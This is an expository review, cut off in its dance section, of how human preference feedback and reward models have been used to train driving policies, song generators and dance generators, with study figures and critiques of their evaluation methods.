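*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of recordings that Waymo, a driverless taxi company, released to test how driving systems handle the unexpected. The set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with video from eight cameras around the car. The segments include cyclists losing control, animals and furniture on the road, cable cars at junctions and people in uniform directing traffic. Such events make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving.

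Raters first find the earliest moment when the event is visible. A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and a program narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be a good response, and score each from 0 to 10. Their software shows the map and the camera images, and lets them move through the recording to see where the other road users went.

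Raters start each path at 10 points. They deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. The deductions add up, and raters may take off more when a path has several faults. The best path in every segment scored at least 6, the minimum for a path to count as safe and feasible.

These human judgements are fairly constrained, because the raters apply criteria that Waymo wrote, and courtesy is not among them. If the deductions are applied literally, a path with one safety fault and a safe path that brakes needlessly and then drives too slowly both score 8. Asking raters which of the two is better would separate them. The public data is also small. Waymo released scores only for the 479 segments meant for checking a system during development, or about 1,400 scored paths.

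### Why random clips miss the dangerous moments

Xu, Lin and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find out how rare these events are. They used hand-written rules and a language model to pick out 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. People then reviewed that material and kept 30% of it, or about 0.03% of the total.

The number matters for any system that, like the one of 2017, asks raters about whatever the policy happens to be doing. Suppose a designer draws 5,500 driving situations at random, as many as there were comparisons for each Atari game. If unusual events fill the same share of clips as of miles, the expected number among them is

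$$5{,}500 \times 0.0003 = 1.65,$$

or about two. There is roughly a one in five chance that the sample contains none at all. (The share of clips may be somewhat higher than the share of miles, since cars tend to slow down when something is wrong.)

The designer would need about 3.3 million clips to collect 1,000 such events at random. Rating them at the Atari raters' pace would take about 3,300 hours, nearly all of it spent on uneventful driving. Picking the most uncertain cases from a pool ten times as large, as Christiano and colleagues did, would help only a little, because a pool of 55,000 situations would contain only about 16 unusual events. Learning how to handle a flock of birds also may not help on a flooded road.

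Researchers therefore have to search for the events before showing anything to raters, as Waymo did. This makes it practical to use human judgement, because raters only judge situations in which the right response is in doubt. But the search finds only the kinds of events covered by its rules or suggested by its language model or a person. It also requires recordings of millions of miles of driving, which few research groups have.

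### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Researchers often grade a driving system by distance error, the average distance between the path it proposes and the path the recorded car took. This treats one reasonable response as the only one. If the recorded car went round a stopped bus, a system that would have waited behind the bus gets a large error, even if waiting was just as sensible.

The main alternative is a rule-based score, such as the one in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark. It combines measures including progress, comfort and the time left before a collision. Calculating that time requires the position and future movement of each obstacle, and Xu, Lin and colleagues point out that a flock of birds is too shapeless to be described this way. The score also deducts heavily for leaving the road, although a driver may have good reason to put two wheels on the verge in an emergency.

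Their own measure, the Rater Feedback Score, compares a proposed path with the three that experts scored. Around each of these lies a rectangle of tolerance. At three seconds it allows 1 metre of error to the side and 4 metres along the road, and at five seconds 1.8 and 7.2 metres. Those figures hold for speeds of 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h) or more, and they shrink to half below walking pace. If an expert gave a path $s$ points, a proposed path earns

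$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the error along the road or to the side and $\tau$ is the tolerance in that direction. Inside the rectangle, the exponent is zero and the proposal earns all $s$ points. Outside, the points fall off steeply. The calculation uses whichever of the three scored paths yields the most points, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any total below 4 to 4.

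Suppose experts gave 10 points to a swerve around a fallen scooter, and a system proposes nearly the same swerve at 40 km/h. After three seconds, its path is half a metre to the side of the experts' 10-point path and earns the full 10. After five seconds, it is 2.7 metres to the side, or 1.5 times the tolerance, and earns $10 \times 0.1^{0.5}$, about 3.2. If neither of the other scored paths is close, the final score is their average, 6.6.

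This method handles both awkward cases. No program has to locate the birds, because people have already judged what to do about them, and a swerve onto the verge can earn 10 points if the experts thought it right. But the experts' scores cover only three responses. A fourth, perhaps a good one, gets 4 points if it lies far from the others. In one published example, a system that turned right when every scored path turned left also got 4. The measure therefore gives little information about how bad the worst responses are, which matters most for safety.

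Xu, Lin and colleagues checked the expert-based score by improving a driving model in ways that should help with unusual events, such as adding cameras. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. Across 19 systems that outside teams submitted, the score correlated only mildly with distance error. One of the systems with the lowest distance errors ranked near the bottom on the experts' scores.

Training on the score also seems to work. Poutine used it as the reward for reinforcement learning and reached 7.986, while AutoVLA, a similar system, used distance error as the reward and reached 7.556. But the two also differed in their training data, and a third system, HMVLM, reached 7.736 without reinforcement learning. Poutine also had an advantage because it was trained on the measure used to rank it.

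### A model in the rater's place

Expert scores are expensive, so Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, asked whether a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, could choose between paths instead. Five of the six authors work at Waymo. Their base model had learned by imitation to predict the movement of eight road users at once. It builds a path from small steps, much as a language model builds a sentence from words, so it can assign a probability to any path, as DPO requires.

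For each situation, the base model generates 12 candidate paths for the car. A program draws each path on an overhead map and passes the maps to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, together with recent camera images, the car's speed and its route. Gemini must describe the scene, list the important objects, predict what they will do and name the risks before it picks one path. The method treats that path as preferred to each of the other 11, and DPO trains the base model on the resulting 11 pairs. Gemini is used only for training, so the car doesn't need to run a large model while driving.

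Xu, Jerfel and colleagues tested the result on Waymo's recordings, against the experts' scores:

| Training added to the base model | Rater Feedback Score | Distance error (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the experts' best path | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation, then pairs from the experts' scores | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 |

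The full method raised the score by 11.94% and cut the distance error by 10.01% compared with the base model. Much of that improvement came from imitating the path that the experts liked best, which accounted for 0.55 points of the 0.87-point rise in score. Training on the pairs then raised the score by 4.07% and cut the distance error by 6.5% compared with the imitation-trained model. Gemini's pairs alone raised the score slightly but clearly increased the distance error.

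This is close to what the finishing-step view predicts. The comparisons improved a policy that could already drive, and they worked much better once it had also imitated good examples. In Enduro, by contrast, a policy that started with random play learned to race from comparisons. This was possible partly because a simulated car can crash thousands of times without doing harm.

In the last two rows of the table, Gemini's pairs gave a score 0.15 points higher than the experts' pairs did, but this doesn't show that Gemini judges driving better. Three scored paths can form only three pairs, against Gemini's 11, and Gemini chose among paths that the base model had produced. Either difference might explain the gap, and the experts' pairs gave the lower distance error. When Xu, Jerfel and colleagues took Gemini's pick in each situation as the answer, it scored 7.30, hardly better than the 7.23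 of the base model's most likely path. They attribute the small gain to the tolerance rectangles, since a path already inside one doesn't score higher by getting closer.

Another variant replaced the pairs with an extra input to the base model, Gemini's one-line recommendation of a manoeuvre, such as a left lane change. With imitation training, this variant scored 8.06 and reduced the distance error to 2.72 metres. Much of the benefit may therefore come from Gemini's interpretation of the scene, regardless of how the driving model receives it. The drawback is that Gemini has to run during every drive.

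### Teaching a driving style

Some differences between drivers are a matter of taste. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a method meant to make a driving model more assertive, for example by having it overtake a slow vehicle instead of following it. The team included staff of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

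Researchers first tried to label driving styles by hand but found it inefficient. Moments when a human driver took over from the automated system were more useful, because people could sort them into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". These takeovers helped the researchers write rules for finding similar situations in a large store of recordings. The final collection held 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving, and people checked a random sample of the labels.

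Despite the paper's title, the method computes rewards with a distance formula instead of fitting a reward model to comparisons. People supplied the examples and the labels. The driving model proposes eight paths for a situation, and each path gets a higher reward the closer it comes to that of the aggressive human driver. Reinforcement learning then makes the paths with above-average rewards more likely. A second term in the training objective keeps the policy near its original behaviour, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF.

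Comparisons were used only for the final test. Five professional annotators compared pairs of paths for 199 recorded situations, without knowing which model had produced which, and chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style. They judged the trained model at least as good as the original 75% of the time, compared with 65% for a model that had only imitated the same clips.

These percentages somewhat overstate the method's success, because ties count in the trained model's favour. A model that had learned nothing would have scored 100%. It is more informative that the annotators preferred the original model about a quarter of the time, even though Li and colleagues had picked situations in which it departed noticeably from the style they wanted. The training also reduced the variety of paths, from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure on the aggressive clips, while imitation raised it slightly.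 Less variety may suit a car that needs one good path, but it leaves fewer alternatives if that path turns out to be unsafe.

The paper's most prominent result, a score of about 94 on NAVSIM, measures a version of the driving model that chose among 100 candidate paths. The score is not evidence about human feedback, because the aggressive clips appear to have played no part in it.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a driving policy to individual drivers instead of a single style. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network learned to match each questionnaire to that person's driving. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the policy for acting as the person had, without anyone comparing two drives during training.

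The policy reproduced personal habits recognisably. On simulated test routes, a program assigned the policy's drives to the right group of drivers 92% of the time for two people from the training data, and 83% for two others. Ten evaluators rated the likeness between each driver and the imitation at around 8 out of 10. However, people may not want to be driven the way they drive. Someone who brakes late at the wheel may dislike late braking as a passenger. Asking them to compare two rides would reveal this dislike, which a recording of their own driving would not show.

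The same system accepts spoken-style instructions such as "I'm late for work". Here the reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}.$$

For each instruction, a language model proposes the weights, a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision, and experts review its proposals. The three components are ordinary formulas. Comfort, for instance, means that steering and acceleration stay within set limits. The trade-off between safety and time therefore comes from the model and the experts.

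Instructions changed how the car drove. The benchmark's efficiency measure was 18.77% higher under aggressive instructions than under conservative ones, while the difference was only 3.70% for the model that Wang and colleagues built theirs on. But the share of routes that the car completed successfully fell from 71.6% to 67.4%, in a test that ended a drive at the first collision. Following one passenger's preferences may therefore put other people on the road at risk.

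### Asking about safety separately

Asking only which of two drives is better mixes performance with safety. A rater who prefers the faster of two U-turns may not have noticed that it nearly clipped a parked car, or may have decided that the speed was worth the risk. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore ask separately which clip does the task better and whether each clip is safe.

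Their method, PRESA, trains the policy directly on both, without a reward model. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid \sigma; \pi)\big] \ge \delta.$$

The first part is related to the DPO loss. It makes the actions in the preferred clip $\sigma^+$ more likely than those in the other clip $\sigma^-$, measured relative to a policy trained by imitation. In the second part, $y$ is the label "safe" or "unsafe". The quantity $p(y \mid \sigma; \pi)$ is high when the policy has made a safe clip more likely than the average clip, or an unsafe one less likely. The designer chooses $\delta$, and a value near 1 means the policy must respect nearly all the labels. During training, the algorithm gives the safety part more weight when the policy falls short of $\delta$ and less when it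 doesn't, so nobody has to choose a fixed weighting of safety against speed.

Most of the tests used answers from a program with access to the true rewards and costs. On three simulated driving tasks, PRESA kept the average cost at 0.44, where anything up to 1 counts as safe. A competing method that learned separate models of reward and cost had an average cost of 1.28. It also earned more reward, 0.39 against 0.27, so PRESA's drives were safer but slower or less complete.

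Gong and colleagues also collected answers from people for two tasks in a simple traffic simulator, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators, who didn't know which method had produced which drive, judged 85% of PRESA's drives to be safe on average, compared with 77% for a policy that had learned from general preferences alone and 63% for the rival method with separate models. PRESA also did best at completing the task.

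The direction of these results makes sense, but the test was small. The researchers evaluated each method on 10 drives with each of three random starting points. If that makes 30 drives per task, the gap between PRESA and general preferences at the intersection, 87% against 80%, is about two drives. Even the best method produced one unsafe drive in seven, in a setting far simpler than a city street.

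### Turning takeovers into comparisons

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* by Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describes a way to treat a person's decision to take the wheel as a preference and use it as training data. A person watches a simulated car in heavy traffic. Once a second, the program calculates where the car's current action would take it over the next second and draws the path on the screen. If the path runs into another vehicle or off the road, the person takes over with a game controller.

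Each takeover yields several comparisons, because the method assumes that the person prefers their own action to the car's both at that moment and at each of the next four positions on the predicted path. The car therefore learns how to act in places it never reached because the person stepped in. The assumption becomes less reliable further along the path, since a sharp turn that avoids a collision now may be wrong half a second later. Cai and colleagues found that four positions worked best in the driving task. Using fewer left out too many dangerous situations, and using more produced too many false comparisons.

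The car trained for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, and the person controlled it for 2,900 of those steps. It then reached its destination in 76% of test drives, compared with 95% for the human driver. The best of the other methods that learned from takeovers succeeded in 46% of drives, after 4,900 steps under human control. A policy that only imitated 20,000 steps of human driving never reached the destination.

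The comparisons could not do this alone. In further tests, where a trained network stood in for the person, the full method succeeded 81% of the time. The success rate fell to 42% without the comparisons and to 4% without imitation of the person's corrections. Gemini's pairs also depended on imitation, but less. A comparison shows which of two actions is better, but when most actions in a task are bad, the policy also needs an example of a good one.

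Takeovers are attractive because they take little extra effort wherever somebody already supervises the car. They also come from the policy's own behaviour as training proceeds, like the 2017 comparisons and unlike a fixed set of recordings. But the method relies on the person always knowing the right correction and carrying it out well. It also can't teach the car about events the car never meets, so the 0.03% figure applies here too.

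### From recordings and simulators to the road

None of these five experiments trained or tested a policy on a public road, and only some used human comparisons as the training signal.

| Work | Where the training signal came from | Where the test took place |
|---|---|---|
| VL-DPO (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues) | A vision-language model's choices, plus imitation of the paths that experts scored highest | Recorded drives |
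| TrajHF (Li and colleagues) | A distance formula applied to human driving that rules and people had labelled aggressive | Recorded drives, with human judges |
| Drive My Way (Wang and colleagues) | Individual people's driving; formulas weighted by a language model and experts | Simulator, with human judges |
| PRESA (Gong and colleagues) | People's comparisons and safety labels in two tasks, a program's answers in the rest | Simulator, with human judges for the two tasks |
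| Takeovers (Cai and colleagues) | People's interventions, or those of a trained network | Simulator |

A test on recorded drives is limited because nothing in the recording reacts. If the proposed path cuts in front of a van, the van carries on as it did when it was recorded. The test also ends after a few seconds, before a small error can grow into a large one. Waymo's team chose this kind of test because realistically simulating what the cameras would see takes too much computing. The simulators in the other experiments let errors accumulate, but their traffic is simpler than real traffic.

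Waymo and Li Auto's involvement shows that companies with cars on the road take these methods seriously. It doesn't show that their customers ride in cars trained this way, since both teams' published results come from recorded drives. A road test would also have the same rarity problem, because at Waymo's rate, 10,000 miles of ordinary driving would include only about three miles of the events for which human judgement matters most.

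## What has been tried in song composition

Researchers can ask people useful questions about songs without first searching for rare emergencies, as they must for driving, where that search is the biggest problem. Song researchers also have fewer automatic checks, so they have relied more on human judgement than driving researchers have, using from 2,000 to 300,000 comparisons.

### One listener and 7,400 comparisons

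*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes one of the early attempts, made by the independent writer Gwern Branwen working alone. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he took the code that Ziegler and colleagues had released for language models and applied it to folk tunes. The tunes were in ABC notation, which represents melodies with letters, numbers and bar lines, so a small version of GPT-2 could learn to write them as text.

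Branwen listened to about 10 seconds of each tune in a pair and picked the better one. Over 23 rounds of training and rating, he recorded 7,429 comparisons, counting each tie as two, with one win for each tune. This took more than 40 hours. He managed about 200 comparisons an hour before he needed a rest. He couldn't do anything else while rating, because even a little reading made him forget the first tune before he could compare it with the second.

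He then compared the trained policy with the base model on 210 pairs of tunes, without knowing which model had written which. He preferred the trained policy's tune in 93 pairs, or 44%. If training had made no difference, a result at least this far from half would turn up about one time in ten, so the test doesn't show that training made the tunes worse. But training clearly hadn't produced the improvement he wanted. By contrast, a simple clean-up of the notation in the training data made an immediate difference.

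During training, the policy kept collapsing into repeating a single note or short phrase. Branwen tried blacklisting these patterns, without success. He also strengthened the KL penalty, which made the collapse sudden instead of gradual but didn't prevent it.

Branwen suspected that the reward model had never learned enough about what he liked, possibly because he had supplied too few comparisons. The pairs may also have been uninformative. Ziegler and colleagues' raters compared continuations of the same text, while Branwen compared unrelated tunes, which differ in so many ways that one answer reveals little about any one difference. He likens this to running an experiment on random people instead of identical twins. The reward model may also have learned to recognise faulty notation instead of good music, because about 71% of the final data came from a script that automatically marked down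 tunes with broken notation or blacklisted patterns.

Disagreement between listeners, at least, cannot explain the failure, since every rating by ear came from the same person.

### 300,000 choices by the public

Google DeepMind collected 40 times as many comparisons by letting the public make them. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) started from MusicLM, a base model that produces audio from a description such as "upbeat workout music". Google put a version online. Visitors typed a description, were given two 20-second clips, and could award a trophy to the one they preferred. The site gave no instructions on what to listen for, because the team wanted to capture people's overall taste. The team kept only choices by users who had listened to both clips, which left 300,000. A survey, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025), calls this the largest known dataset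 of human preferences for music.

The team used the choices to train a reward model that took in the description and the audio. A model trained from scratch predicted users' choices no better than chance, but one that started from a copy of MusicLM was right for 60% of the 15,000 pairs they had set aside for testing. That is a small improvement on chance, but too large to be luck with so many pairs. Members of the team also listened to 156 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the users 60% of the time. For comparisons of text summaries, agreement was between 73% and 77%.

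Cideron and colleagues then trained three versions of MusicLM with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. The first used two automatic rewards, one for how well the audio matched the description and one for sound quality. The second used the reward model trained on users' choices. The third started from the first and continued training with that reward model.

Experienced listeners compared the results on 101 descriptions, with three judging each pair of clips. They scored each clip from 1 to 5, considering its match to the description, sound quality and overall appeal.

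| Version | Wins against MusicLM, ties excluded | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | – | 3.07 |
| Automatic rewards | 83% | 3.54 |
| Users' choices | 74% | 3.54 |
| Automatic rewards, then users' choices | 87% | 3.82 |

A reward model with 60% accuracy can still produce a policy that wins 74% of the time. The two clips in each user's pair came from the same model and the same description, so it was often hard to tell which was better. Training moves the policy towards whatever users favoured on average, and its clips can end up differing from MusicLM's more than two MusicLM clips usually differ from each other.

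More surprisingly, the two automatic rewards did about as well as 300,000 human choices. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the users' choices, since listeners in the test were asked to consider the same two qualities that the automatic rewards measured. The sound-quality score also depended on people, because its network was trained on clips that human raters had scored. The strongest evidence for asking the public is that users' choices still helped after training with the automatic rewards. The combined version won 66% of its comparisons against the version with automatic rewards alone.

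Users chose the clip that better matched the description only 51.6% of the time, and the clip with better sound quality 53.3% of the time. The reward model was just as accurate without the description, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 56% when it received only three to five seconds of audio. Sound quality changes little within a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it. Cideron and colleagues conclude that users also responded to something that takes longer to hear, which the researchers call musicality. The drop in accuracy supports this conclusion, but it was only four percentage points, and the clips were only 20 seconds long.

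Users' choices also allowed much less training than the automatic rewards did. After fewer than 2,000 steps, the policy began to over-optimise the reward model trained on those choices, raising its score without making better music. The automatic rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise.

### Separate rewards for separate qualities

Newer systems generate whole songs with vocals. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that generates songs up to five minutes long. Its base model learned from more than 6 million hours of recordings, first in 90-second passages and then at full length.

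For preference training, the team divides song quality into musicality, lyric accuracy and how closely the song matches the user's request. For each quality, they write a set of prompts, generate songs from them, collect people's preferences and train a separate reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The separate models keep a better melody from hiding unclear words, and the separate safety questions in driving serve a similar purpose.

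The team then trains the song generator in two stages, and the order depends on how the generator works. WanSong is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and turns it into a song step by step. To teach it this, the training program mixes a real song $X_1$ with noise $X_0$:

$$X_t = t\,X_1 + (1-t)\,X_0.$$

The mixture is almost all noise when $t$ is near 0, so the model can predict only the broad outline of the song. By the time $t$ is near 1, only the details remain to be filled in.

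The first stage is DPO, which trains the model at every value of $t$. Chen and colleagues argue that this improves the overall structure, but DPO learns only from the contrast between a preferred song and a rejected one, which they consider a noisy signal. The second stage, ReFL, feeds the generated song into a reward model and calculates how a small change to each of the generator's parameters would affect the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to discover this by trying many songs. But ReFL works only near the end of the process, when little noise is left, so it mostly improves details. The team also found it more prone to exploiting faults in the reward model. They therefore use DPO for the overall structure and then ReFL for the details.

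The reasoning is plausible, but the team doesn't report testing the two stages in the opposite order, or the generator without them. They compared only the finished system with other companies' systems. On 200 test songs in four languages, WanSong had a pronunciation error rate of 7.4%, compared with 9.9% for Suno V5.5, a leading commercial system.

The musicality results depend on which program scores the songs. Chen and colleagues' own scoring model gave WanSong 5.49 out of 10 and the next best system 4.31. But SongBench, a public scoring program, gave both WanSong and Suno V5 6.17, and SongEval, another public program, put Suno V5 ahead by 0.01. The team trusts its own model more because it was trained on 80,000 human-annotated songs, far more than either public program. They may be right, but if the annotators' taste resembled that of the people whose preferences trained WanSong, the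 model would score WanSong higher for that reason alone.

### What preference training added in one system

StepFun, another Chinese company, provides a cleaner before-and-after comparison. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes songs of up to five and a half minutes. StepFun trained it on more than 100 million songs, then on a smaller selection of high-quality examples.

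To collect preferences, the team chose about 500 prompts and made four combinations of description and lyrics from each, about 2,000 in total. The system generated four candidate songs for every combination. Music experts ranked the four songs, considering musicality, melody and harmony, singing, sound quality, and how well each song followed the request. Each ranking gave six pairs of songs, but the team kept only the pair with the largest gap in preference. The team then used DPO to train the system on these roughly 2,000 pairs.

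The two songs in each pair have the same lyrics and description, so the design avoids one of Branwen's suspected mistakes. Keeping the widest gap also removes many of the close comparisons that an expert might judge differently another day, but it means the system never learns from the finer distinctions the experts made.

Feng and colleagues used several automatic judges to score the system before and after DPO. The last column of the table gives the best result among four commercial systems (two versions of Suno, plus Mureka and MiniMax) in the paper's main comparison.

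| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO | Best commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicality (SongBench, 1–10) | 5.64 | 5.75 | 5.94 |
| Average of seven qualities (SongBench, 1–10) | 6.54 | 6.64 | 6.89 |
| Enjoyment (AudioBox, 1–10) | 7.63 | 7.71 | 7.68 |
| Production quality (AudioBox, 1–10) | 8.27 | 8.39 | 8.30 |
| Match to the description (similarity score) | 0.416 | 0.447 | 0.444 |

Training on only 2,000 preference pairs raised all five of StepAudio 3 Music's scores. The gains were small on a ten-point scale, but so are the differences between leading systems. The model went from slightly behind the best commercial system to slightly ahead on three of the five measures, and closed about a third of the gap in musicality.

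It is less certain that people would hear the difference, because the team did not ask listeners to compare songs from before and after DPO. They generated only one song per request, so the scores don't show how much results vary between attempts. They had also used SongBench to select some of the earlier training data, so it is not a fully independent measure.

StepAudio 3 Music can also write a plan before it generates any sound, giving the key, tempo, chords and melody in the ABC notation that Branwen used. In another experiment by the same team, a language model edited this plan, and the SongBench average rose by 0.08 compared with generating the song directly. DPO had raised it by 0.10. On this measure, a language model with some knowledge of music theory improved the songs almost as much as the experts' rankings did, without anyone listening to a song.

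### Counting wrong sounds instead of asking about taste

Song generators often skip a line of the lyrics, repeat one, or stop before the song is over. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a program instead of human listeners to detect these mistakes and turn them into preferences. A speech recogniser transcribes the singing, and another program converts the transcript into phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. The phoneme error rate measures how much these differ from the phonemes in the lyrics. Comparing phonemes instead of written words matters for Chinese songs, because singing obscures the tones that distinguish many words and the recogniser often picks the wrong character.

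LeVo, an openly available song generator, produces four songs for each prompt. A program then pairs two songs if one has over 40 more wrong phonemes than the other, and treats the more accurate one as preferred. If no songs differ by that much, it pairs the best with the worst. Another rule catches local failures that an overall count could miss, such as more than 10 phonemes left out of a stretch of 15. People labelled 360 songs to help set these rules, and the program did the rest of the labelling.

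DPO on these pairs reduced the phoneme error rate by 7.4%. PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 4.9% and 4.7%. According to Zhang and colleagues, musical quality didn't decline.

Their work with PPO also exposed a difficulty with long songs. The generator builds a two-minute song from about 3,000 small units of sound, and the reward arrives only after the last one. PPO commonly passes the reward back with a small reduction at each step. If each step keeps 99% of it, the share that reaches the first unit is

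$$0.99^{3000} \approx 8 \times 10^{-14},$$

which is effectively nothing. The opening of the song would learn nothing from how the whole turned out. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the reduction, so the full reward reaches every unit. The drawback is that the reward by itself no longer indicates which passage earned it.

A phoneme count is easy to compute and consistent, and people who type in lyrics presumably want to hear them. But it measures nothing else about the song, so a dull tune with perfect diction gets full marks. A song loses points when the singer slurs a word for effect or adds an "oh" before the chorus, and also when the recogniser mishears a word.

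Sound quality is a broader measure, but training on it alone also has limits. When Cideron and colleagues did so, the predicted quality of the clips rose from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5. But after 10,000 steps, their model of users' choices began to give the music lower scores. That model was right only 60% of the time, so its scores are weak evidence about any single clip, but the decline suggests that as the sound got cleaner, the music eventually lost something listeners valued.

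### Programs that predict which song people prefer

If a program could predict listeners' choices reliably, developers could train on its scores and save listeners' time. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an openly available program for this purpose and trained it on about 17,500 comparisons from four public collections. Three contain choices by crowdworkers or website visitors. The fourth contains professional musicians' ratings of individual songs, which the team converted into comparisons by pairing songs with clearly different ratings.

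TuneJury gave the higher score to the song people preferred in 70.9% of 2,035 pairs that were not used in training. Agreement was 91% on the pairs made from musicians' ratings, which the team had selected for a clear difference in quality, and about 68% on the rest. TuneJury's choices were more reliable when the gap between the two scores was wider. They were no better than chance when the scores were nearly equal, but right 97% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps.

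Kim and colleagues also compared several judges on two other collections, and the table shows how often each agreed with people. One judge, CMI-RM, had an advantage on the first collection because it was trained on comparisons from the same source.

| Judge | What it learned from | CMI-Pref, 500 pairs | Music Arena, 1,340 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval-RM | Musicians' ratings | 72.4% | 73.9% |
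| CMI-RM | Human comparisons and many more by a language model | 78.2% | 73.4% |
| TuneJury | Human comparisons | 71.4% | 71.9% |
| MuQ-Eval | Experts' ratings | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| AudioBox | Ratings of audio | 71.6% | 67.4% |
| PAM | No music ratings | 66.4% | 67.1% |

People don't fully agree with one another, so no program can match their votes perfectly. Two members of the team each judged 30 of the Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes, and they matched the original voter on 19 (63%) and 21 (70%) of them. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the best programs may already predict a stranger's choice about as well as another person can.

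These judges are more useful for comparing systems than for comparing individual songs. On two of its four collections, TuneJury's ranking of the song generators almost exactly matched their ranking by win rate with listeners (correlations of 0.98 and 0.96). Errors about single songs tend to cancel out over hundreds of songs. This makes StepAudio 3 Music's small gains more credible, since they are averages over more than 300 songs. But TuneJury had trained on other comparisons from the same collections, so the ranking test was easy.

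TuneJury is less accurate on songs from new generators. On votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ended, its agreement with listeners fell to about 54%, barely better than chance. In April it was about 64%. Part of the drop reflects pairs that were hard for anyone to judge. The rest seems to arise because each generator has a characteristic sound, and TuneJury scores all songs from an unfamiliar generator too high or too low. The team recovered around five percentage points by correcting for this with about 100 new comparisons. Such a model therefore needs regular new comparisons from listeners, especially if developers use it to train generators, whose sound keeps changing.

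### Whole songs, new songs and songs that last

The improvements in these experiments are mostly in sound quality, correct lyrics and the appeal of short passages. There is much less evidence about long-range structure. Branwen judged 10 seconds of music at a time, and Google's users judged 20. StepFun's experts ranked the system's candidate songs, so their judgements are more relevant to structure, but the published before-and-after comparison does not score it separately.

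Automatic judges don't fill this gap well. TuneJury averages its description of the audio over the whole recording before scoring, so it would probably give a song nearly the same score if someone rearranged the verses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging loses variation within a long song. SongBench does rate structure, and the edited plans raised StepAudio 3 Music's structure score from 6.55 to 6.64. Even so, Feng and colleagues list complex arrangements and connections across long stretches of time among the areas their system still needs to improve.

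The tests largely don't measure originality. Listeners hear two songs and choose one, and nobody checks whether either resembles an existing song or the last 50 from the same system. A generator using one pleasing formula for each genre could do very well. StepFun's method of selecting training examples may encourage this, since it keeps the songs in each genre with the highest SongBench ratings for musicality.

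No one in these experiments asked listeners to return to a song weeks later. The closest measure is SongEval's memorability score, on which WanSong got 4.57 and Suno V5 got 4.53. But that score is a program's prediction of how people would rate a song when they hear it.

Most of the tests also compare AI systems only with each other. In the Music Arena run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, for example, people vote between two songs without knowing which system made each one. StepAudio 3 Music came fourth in a preliminary ranking, which is good independent evidence that people enjoy its songs about as much as those of rival systems.

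One of the datasets behind TuneJury includes human music. Crowdworkers compared generated music with recordings from MTG-Jamendo, a public music collection, and the real recordings won narrowly, in about 59% of comparisons. The dataset dates from 2025, before the newest generators. Choosing between two pieces is also only a modest test of songwriting, and the crowdworkers' choices may have depended on genre or instruments as much as on quality.

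People rated a separate set of clips specifically for musicality, and they put real music ahead of all four generators. TuneJury ranked real music third, behind two of the generators. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to its training data, which included few comparisons with real music. A developer who used TuneJury as a reward could therefore train a generator away from the qualities that made people rate real music highest.

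## What has been tried in dance and choreography

The dance generators described here learned mainly by imitating recorded dancers. None learned from choreographers' comparisons, whereas song generators have been trained on up to 300,000 human choices. (Despite their names, DanceGRPO and RewardDance are methods for training image and video generators.) People did judge many of the finished dances, which makes it possible to check whether the usual automatic scores reflect what viewers like. The closest examples of learning from comparisons are a reward model for general human movement and a drone that learned acrobatics.

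### From music or text to a sequence of poses

A dance generator produces a moving skeleton. The generator in *MATHDance* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) outputs 30 poses per second. Each pose consists of 147 numbers that give the dancer's position and the rotation of every joint.

One network first learns to compress recorded movement into units lasting about a quarter of a second. There are 1,000 possible units for the upper body and 1,000 for the lower body, which gives a million combinations. A second network takes in the music and a genre label and chooses the next units one step at a time, as a language model does with text. A decoder then turns the units back into poses. Other dance generators are diffusion models, as is the song system WanSong.

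Choosing units one by one would suit DPO, as it did with driving paths. But the generator learned from 12-second clips and composes longer dances by sliding a 12-second window along the music, so by the end of a long dance it has no direct access to the opening.

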